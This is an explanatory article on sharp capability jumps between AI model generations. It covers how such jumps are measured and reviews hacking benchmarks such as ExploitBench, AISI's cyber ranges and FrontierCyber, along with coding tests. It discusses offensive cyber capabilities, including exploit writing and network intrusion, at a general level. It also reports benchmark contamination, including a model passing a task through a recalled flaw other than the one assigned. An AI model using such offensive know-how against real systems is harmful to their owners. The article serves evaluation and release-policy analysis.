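# Sharp capability jumps between AI model generations and what they mean for release decisions

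## What is a sharp capability jump, and how is it measured?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated computer network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every completed run.

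A sharp capability jump is a rise from near-zero to substantial success on a defined set of tasks between one model and its successor. A model generation is a released model and its direct successor from the same developer, regardless of their version numbers. "Near-zero" and "substantial" have no exact cut-offs, so borderline cases require judgment.

A large rise in capability is not always a sharp jump. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models solved fewer than 5% of the hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. Many models came out in between, so these figures alone do not show a sharp jump. The definition also misses some sudden changes. A newer saved version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed markedly better in AISI's tests than the version AISI had tested before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns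 that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

### How a test of an agent works

An agent is a model that acts through software by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* breaks a test of an agent into a few parts. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a defined success criterion. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. A grader, usually another piece of software, checks the outcome.

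A run begins with a clean copy of the test environment. The harness gives the model the goal, then carries out each command the model issues and returns the output. This continues until the model finishes or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write (a token is a word or part of a word). Then the grader checks the result. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators run each task more than once, and AISI usually runs each task ten times.

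For hacking, the environment is often a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI built its earlier ranges as chains of planted weaknesses, with no active defenders. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newer range called Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find its own.

A benchmark score depends on the set-up as well as the model. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved the same model's performance by up to 59%. Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the configurations with the most and least computing resources. A fair comparison of two model generations therefore uses the same token budget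 and computing resources for both.

Scoring rules can also change how large a jump looks. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, has 32 steps. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is from 0% to 30% if measured by full solves, but from 50% to 69% if measured by average steps completed, which few people would call a sharp jump.

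### Success rate and repeated attempts

The success rate, also written pass@1, is the share of single attempts that solve a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. For one task and independent attempts with success rate p, the formula is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (pass@20). Someone who can retry easily and loses nothing by failing would already get substantial use from a model that looks nearly useless on pass@1. If its successor succeeds on 60% of attempts, the jump is much smaller for a user with 20 tries, whose chance of success rises from 64% to nearly 100%, than for a user with only one.

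An average success rate over many tasks doesn't determine pass@10. If a model averages 50% because it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is also 50%. If it averages 50% because it solves each task half the time, its pass@10 is 99.9%.

### Saturation and headroom

A test can show a jump only if it has headroom, which is the share of the test that current models still fail. A test is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce on a test of that size. They count a test as saturated if the gap is no larger than chance could produce and scores are near the highest level anyone has observed. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model tests they examined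 were saturated.

When the top models are indistinguishable but score low, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead. A stagnated test can become informative again when a new kind of model arrives, and a sharp jump can show up on a test where all current models score near zero.

Anthropic notes that at the other end of the scale, where a test is close to saturation, large gains in capability appear as small gains in score. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The next model can gain at most two points on the first test and none on the second, however much more capable it is.

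### Time horizon

One way around a fixed ceiling is to measure the length of the tasks a model can handle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, proposed this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a human rather than the model. METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

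Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR measures a model's 50% horizon. Human experts are timed as they do the tasks. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The curve is a straight line once success is expressed as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, follows

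log-odds = b × (log h − log t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Take b = 1 for simplicity, which makes the odds equal to h divided by t. A model with a one-hour horizon then has odds of 1 to 4 on a four-hour task, a 20% success rate. A successor with a four-hour horizon has even odds on it. Each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds on every task.

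AISI prefers a stricter 80% standard for its hacking tasks and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. Horizons also become hard to measure once a model can solve the longest tasks available. Only six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the upper limit of its horizon is very uncertain.

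### Three ways to size the same jump

The simplest measure is the difference in success rates, in percentage points. It is the most directly relevant to use and misuse because it is the number of additional attempts per hundred that will succeed.

The change in odds compares the models' odds of success instead. Medical researchers often report results this way. AISI did too when it found that non-experts with access to AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people who had only the internet. Odds are useful for comparing jumps on easy and hard tests, since a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% barely changes them.

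The remaining measure is how many months ahead of trend the new model is. An evaluator draws a trend through earlier models' scores, finds when the trend would have reached the new score, and counts the months between that date and the model's release. Epoch AI, a research group, applied this method to the combined results of about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. The result depends heavily on how fast the trend rises. AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking time horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they doubled every 4.7 months. A model with four times the predicted horizon is two doublings ahead, or 16 months at the slower pace and just over 9 months at the faster one.

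The larger of two jumps by one of these measures can be the smaller by another. The scores below are invented, and the two models are three months apart on both tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's success rate | 1% | 40% |
| Newer model's success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Gain in percentage points | 19 | 40 |
| Odds multiplied by | about 25 | 6 |
| Earlier trend in the odds | doubling every month | doubling every four months |
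| Months ahead of trend | 1.6 | 7.3 |

The jump is bigger on Test B when measured in percentage points or months, but bigger on Test A when measured in odds. Only Test A fits the definition of a sharp jump, because only its scores started near zero. If an announcement gives only one measure, readers can't tell whether the jump is like Test A's or Test B's.

### What a dozen attempts can show

Runs on a cyber range are slow. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours for that model's successful runs on Zero Energy. Evaluators therefore often run only ten or twelve attempts, so the resulting percentages look more precise than they are.

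Suppose a model fails 12 times out of 12. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^12, which drops to 5% when p is about 22%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only rates above 22%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all 12 attempts about 7% of the time. Likewise, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%. (These are one-sided limits; a two-sided 95% interval reaches to about 26% and 74%.) The textbook formula for the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, is not useful when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because it gives an error of zero.

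If a model fails every attempt at a task, an evaluator would need 59 attempts to bring the upper limit on its success rate down to 5%. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running attempts while an estimate is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

A small number of attempts can still show that a jump took place. If two models had the same true success rate, a split of 0 of 12 against 12 of 12 would occur in less than one in a million comparisons. The size of the jump is less certain. The raw results give a gain of 100 percentage points and an infinite increase in the odds of success, but if the older model is at its upper limit of 22% and the newer one at its lower limit of 78%, the gain is 56 points and the odds rise about twelvefold. Smaller observed differences may be due to chance. With ten attempts each, two models that both succeed about half the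 time would differ by three or more successes, such as 3 of 10 against 6 of 10, in roughly one comparison out of four.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Anthropic points out that leftover files or a shared shortage of memory can make several runs fail or succeed for the same reason, in which case twelve runs provide less information than twelve independent ones would. The twelve runs also test only one task, so perfect success on one simulated network doesn't set a lower limit on the success rate against a different one.

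In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model scores zero on a task over 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. A later model's success on the unchanged task shows that it can be solved, but not that the older model had a fair chance to solve it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledges GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

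### Why jumps matter for release

AI companies tie some of their safety measures to test results. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below that level, at "High", and later announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra.

A staged release expands access to a model in steps, adding users or functions as evidence and safeguards improve. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get access over the next few days.

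Both devices work best when ability grows gradually. Imagine a company that starts building stronger safeguards once a model solves 20% of some hacking test, because it expects to need them at 60%. If successive models score 5%, 12%, 22%, 38% and 61%, the company has two generations to build them. If they score 0% and then 95%, the first model to trigger the work already needs the finished safeguards. The company must then hold the model back, confine it to a few users, or release it with safeguards designed for a weaker model. It may also have no harder test ready to show how far the new ability extends. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the two Astra models scored too high for it to measure further gains the first time they were tested on it.

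## Which hacking tests went from almost no successes to many?

The best documented jumps of 2026 are in hacking tests. Most are either from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, or from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a zero-day is one that the software's makers don't know about yet. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. The most powerful exploits give the attacker arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target. Using a flaw to crash a program is much easier than writing a full exploit for it, and several of the sharpest jumps were in writing exploits.

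### Exploits for Firefox 147

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how often Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview turned vulnerabilities in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find these vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

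The well-known comparison of 2 with 181 combines results from two experiments. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Anthropic's original work on Firefox, and the Mythos Preview figure comes from a benchmark that Anthropic later built from that work. *Section 3*, an online summary of the hacking chapter in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes the benchmark. A system card is the document on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Each model received 50 groups of crashes from the engine and had five attempts at each group, 250 in all. An attempt earned full marks for arbitrary code execution and half marks for a controlled crash.

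Mythos Preview got at least half marks in 84.0% of attempts and full marks in 72.4% (the 181 of 250). On the same test, Opus 4.6 got at least half marks in 15.2% of attempts. In this controlled comparison, the success rate rose by 69 percentage points and the odds of success rose 29-fold. That is a very large gain, but Opus 4.6 was already at least partly successful in about one attempt in seven. The gap was wider for full exploits. Opus 4.6 could fully exploit only one of the bugs, and not reliably, while Mythos Preview could exploit four.

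The 50 groups were also less varied than they look, because almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, or 11 attempts if the reduced test also had 250. Its combined rate of full and partial successes barely changed, at 85.2%, because most of its attempts now ended in partial success. Opus 4.6 dropped to 7.6%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 4.4% to 12.0%, and the suggested explanation is that it had been recognizing the two best bugs and wasting its attempts on them.

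Whether the jump remains after this change depends on what counts as success. If partial results count, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview grows to a 70-fold difference in odds. For full exploits, nearly all of the jump comes from two bugs. That might not matter to an attacker, who needs only one working exploit to attack a given program, but it makes 72.4% a poor estimate of how often Mythos Preview could exploit a new bug in the same engine. The exploits also ran in a JavaScript shell, which is the engine on its own. An attack on a normal browser would have to get past further protections.

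A broader test at Anthropic better shows how general the change was. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, then graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced 150 to 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2, and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, roughly twice as many as either of the other models, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also took complete control of ten fully patched targets, which neither of the others did even once. Ten out of 7,000 is a success rate of only 0.14%, so this isn't a sharp jump by rate, though ten new ways into patched software could do a lot of damage.

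Older tests showed little difference between the two models. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities, the score rose from 67% to 83%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, both models solved everything.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. Academic researchers published two harder tests within about a month, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

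ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities in five tiers that end in arbitrary code execution. Software checks each capability, with no human or AI judge. Every model used the same harness, with a limit of 300 turns (model steps). Each model had three attempts per vulnerability in a plain version of the test and three more in a version with occasional prompts about the remaining budget.

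Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities in at least one of six attempts (pass@6). No other model on that harness achieved it even once. Opus 4.6 failed all 246 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 1.2% at 95% confidence. This is a much cleaner comparison than the Firefox one, though Mythos Preview's success rate on single attempts may have been lower than 21 of 41.

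The lower tiers show that Opus 4.6 had already improved on earlier models. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models could build some parts of an exploit inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains the damage from a flaw in the engine. Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did for more than half the flaws. If the score had counted only code execution, Opus 4.6 would have ranked level with models that could only trigger the flaws.

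ExploitGym is larger and more varied, with 898 known vulnerabilities from open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). An attempt counts as a success only if the model breaks in through the intended flaw. With two hours per attempt and some security protections off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks (1.7%) and Mythos Preview on 157 (17.5%), about a 12-fold increase in the odds of success. The totals were 36 and 226 when break-ins through other flaws were included. Mythos Preview improved on all three kinds of target, so two easily exploited bugs can't explain the increase.

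Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They used 12 real thefts that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. Although it had jumped on ExploitBench, its result here was roughly in line with the steady, very fast trend of Anthropic's earlier models, starting with Claude Opus 4.5.

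### OpenAI's contamination check

Four months later, OpenAI ran its own models on ExploitBench and reported scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company gave the model five attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities and counted how many of the 16 capabilities it demonstrated across those attempts. A single case of arbitrary code execution earned all 16. The score is the average share of capabilities demonstrated per vulnerability, not the share of vulnerabilities fully exploited, so Sol's 78.5% can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41.

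OpenAI suspected that contamination, the presence of a test's problems or solutions in the model's training data, had contributed to the perfect score. In one attempt, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different published vulnerability and used it to execute code.

For the follow-up check described in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution at a rate of 39.0%, compared with 5.5% for Sol. In a footnote to its launch announcement, OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. With the higher figure, the odds of success rise about fivefold rather than 11-fold, and Sol's starting rate is no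 longer clearly near zero.

The check shows that memory can't account for all of Astra's ability, since the model could not have learned about these 20 flaws in training. It doesn't show how much of the 100% came from memory, because the original score gives credit for partial progress and the new one doesn't, and the newer flaws may be harder. OpenAI notes that some of them may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, in which case even a perfect model would score below 100%. Twenty flaws in a single engine are also a small sample, and the model's developer picked them.

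Two further tests in the system card are hard to contaminate. One of them, SRE-Bench, has 262 program files built from 19 privately developed programs, and the model must work out how each one functions without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of them in a single attempt and Astra solved 88.0%. Within four attempts, Sol solved 68.7%, still fewer than Astra solved in one, and Astra solved 99.2%. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%. Its actual score was much lower, so its failures must have been concentrated on tasks that it could hardly ever do.

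Sandbox Bench comes closer to a jump from near-zero. Its 22 targets are modeled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems, and all but one of their vulnerabilities were zero-days. Sol broke into one target and Astra into ten. If the two models were equally able, a result this lopsided in Astra's favor would occur only about once in 500 comparisons. OpenAI is withholding the names of the software until its makers have had time to fix the flaws, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test for now.

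On ExploitGym, the score rose modestly, from 30.3% for Sol to 42.4% for Astra. OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark with 869 tasks, kept it offline and removed the time limit, so neither score is comparable with the 17.5% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of an older model that OpenAI built for security work, had already come close to Astra's score. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. If the conditions were similar, specializing GPT-5.5 raised the score more than moving from Sol to Astra did.

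### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

All of these tests end once the model has broken into one program, whereas a cyber range requires a series of break-ins. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts each with the same budget of 100 million tokens, and neither finished.

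Three full solves against none is weak evidence by itself that Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally capable and three of their 20 runs were full solves, Mythos Preview would produce all three about one time in ten. Mythos Preview also made more progress on average, 22 steps against 16, and that comparison draws on more data.

Later results strengthen the evidence that something had changed. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The first checkpoint had failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way in. Its failure was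 therefore weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

OpenAI caught up within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Yellow's later article gives 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish either result from the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's 3 of 10. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4% on these tasks, so OpenAI's gain was a moderate 19 points, but on The Last Ones its models went from no full solves to two or three in ten. A moderate gain in skill can raise the success rate more sharply on a test that requires a long chain of steps.

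The Last Ones was an easy target by real-world standards. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered parts for office work, management and research. The protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for the most privileged administrators, and automated security software on the computers. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National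 Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. A model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part without any hints about how to do so.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. This is the largest jump between a model and its direct successor in this section. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The 11 successes imply that its true success rate on this range is at least 76% at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 12 of 12 runs.

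Both Astra models solved the range every time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra shows up in time and cost rather than success rate. The median successful run took 15.4 hours, down from 42.6, and cost $168, down from $429. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models also formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, a kind of behavior AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

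The network was easier to break into than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting position, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so the results can't show how often the Astra models would have solved the range as designed. The error is less of a problem for the comparison between generations because, unless AISI tested Sol on a corrected copy of the range, Sol had the same advantage and still failed.

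Other conditions also favored the attacker. The range had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to signs of an intrusion. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, which would normally block many such requests from the public. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most real organizations rely on cloud services and have many users and old systems. Some of those differences would make a real network harder to attack, but old systems often make it easier. AISI also noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

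### FrontierCyber and other tests by Irregular

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, avoids some of the problems of a simulated network by using real products. Its FrontierCyber test gives a model current software or hardware with no planted flaw, and a goal that Irregular can verify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and Astra on the same 226 tasks. Sol solved 34 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%), about a 3.5-fold increase in the odds of success.

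Irregular sorts the tasks by predicted difficulty.

| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | about 10 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Elite (7 tasks) | 0 | 0 | – |

Sol did about equally well on the first three tiers, and Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels poorly predict which tasks these models can solve. Neither model solved an Elite task, but there were only seven, and a model able to solve one such task in ten would still fail all seven almost half the time.

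None of the tiers fits the definition of a sharp jump very well, because Sol was already solving about one task in seven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had earlier reported a score of 19 of 197, just under 10%, for Sol on a previous version of FrontierCyber. Comparing Astra's 86 of 226 with that older score exaggerates the rise, because it gives a nearly sixfold increase in the odds, much of it due to the change in tasks.

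The gains on Irregular's other tests were uneven. On CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attack scenarios that a model must complete from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Sol solved six of the ten scenarios at least once, and Astra solved nine. On a set of shorter tasks, Astra scored 100% in two of three areas, where Sol had already scored 94% and 85%. In the third area, evasion, Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%, despite ample room to improve. Evasion would matter far more on a network with active defenders than it did on Zero Energy.

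Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place, but OpenAI's own experts reported some. In their tests, Astra took 29 hours to write a working exploit for a build of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. It also gained full privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI let Astra use the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, which may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI published no matching attempt by Sol, Astra's predecessor, so these results don't show how much Astra improved.

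### The cases side by side

Most of the pairs below had the same tasks and similar conditions, but four need more care. The well-known Firefox pair comes from separate experiments. The turn limit limited Sol's results on the newer V8 flaws. AISI tested GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint in separate rounds from the models they are compared with, and the two Mythos Preview checkpoints belong to the same model generation. Each of the two ExploitGym rows is a fair comparison, but their scores can't be combined.

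| Test and measure | Older model | Newer model | Same conditions? | Near-zero start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, full exploits | Opus 4.6: 2 of several hundred | Mythos Preview: 181 of 250 | No | Yes |
| Firefox 147, full or partial | Opus 4.6: 15.2% | Mythos Preview: 84.0% | Yes | No |
| Firefox 147 without the top two bugs, full or partial | Opus 4.6: 7.6% | Mythos Preview: 85.2% (4.4% full) | Yes | Borderline |
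| ExploitBench, code execution | Opus 4.6: 0 of 41 | Mythos Preview: 21 of 41 | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitBench, average score | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% | Yes, with suspected contamination | No |
| 20 newer V8 flaws, code execution | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | GPT-6 Astra: 39.0% | Partly | Borderline |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | Opus 4.6: 15 | Mythos Preview: 157 | Yes | Yes |
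| ExploitGym, 869 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | Yes | No |
| Sandbox Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 22 | GPT-6 Astra: 10 of 22 | Yes | Yes |
| The Last Ones, full solves | Opus 4.6: 0 of 10 | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The Last Ones, full solves | GPT-5.4: 0 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 2 or 3 of 10 | Same range, separate rounds | Yes |
| Cooling Tower, full solves | First Mythos Preview checkpoint: none | Later checkpoint: 3 of 10 | Same range, separate rounds | Yes |
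| Zero Energy, full solves | GPT-5.6 Sol: none | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 | Same range, safeguards off for both | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | Yes | No |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% | Yes | No |

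## Did coding and tool-using agents jump as well?

Coding scores rose a lot between the same pairs of models, but almost none rose from near zero. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve a large share of the problems in most coding tests, which left little room for a sharp jump.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a family of tests made from real bug reports. A model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported scores on several versions, including the three below. The multimodal version adds images, such as screenshots.

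| Version | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 3.1 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 3.7 |

The gain on Verified looks smallest because Opus 4.6 was already within 19.2 points of a perfect score. Mythos Preview eliminated about two thirds of the remaining failures on Verified but only about half of those on Pro, so the Verified gain is larger than the Pro gain when measured in odds.

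Verified is also the least trustworthy of the three. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, two months before the Mythos Preview announcement, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers audited the 138 of its 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was hidden tests that only one particular implementation could pass. In one task, the tests require a function name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

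The other problem was contamination. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning used knowledge of the software's release notes.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Opus 4.6 scored just below that limit. Mythos Preview scored ten points above it, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the faulty tasks. It may have seen the fixes, or it may have become good at guessing what a project's maintainers would write. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic searched for memorized answers and was confident that contamination was not the main source of the model's SWE-bench results. Even so,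 the top ten points probably measure something other than skill at fixing bugs.

Epoch AI also rates the test as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It made a major upgrade to its harness for the test in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month don't give a clean comparison between model generations.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found contamination rarer and milder. The large rise on that benchmark, from 53.4% to 77.8%, is therefore better evidence of a real gain.

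### FrontierCode

Code that no project would accept can still pass every test. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades whether a maintainer would merge the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of the open-source projects concerned, with more than 40 hours of work on each. A change scores zero if it breaks any of the maintainer's firm requirements, and otherwise earns a weighted score for quality.

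In one task, the model must send all warning messages through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, but the maintainer counted the split as a reason to reject the change, because the code would break if someone later altered the function.

On the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Those low scores make the hardest set a natural place to look for a sharp jump, but the published comparison between Sol and Astra covers only the larger sets. In OpenAI's results on version 1.1, Sol scored 47.5% and Astra 53.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, and the score on all 150 rose from 60.6% to 64.5%. OpenAI also instructed Astra to follow each project's conventions and avoid needless files, which may account for some of the gain. Anthropic's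 scores on the 100-task set fell slightly, from 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 50.9% for Fable 5.1. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, any run that finds the solution online scores zero in this version.

Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result on the benchmark reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Scores on version 2.0 cannot be compared with those on version 1.1, but models clearly have room to improve on the new test.

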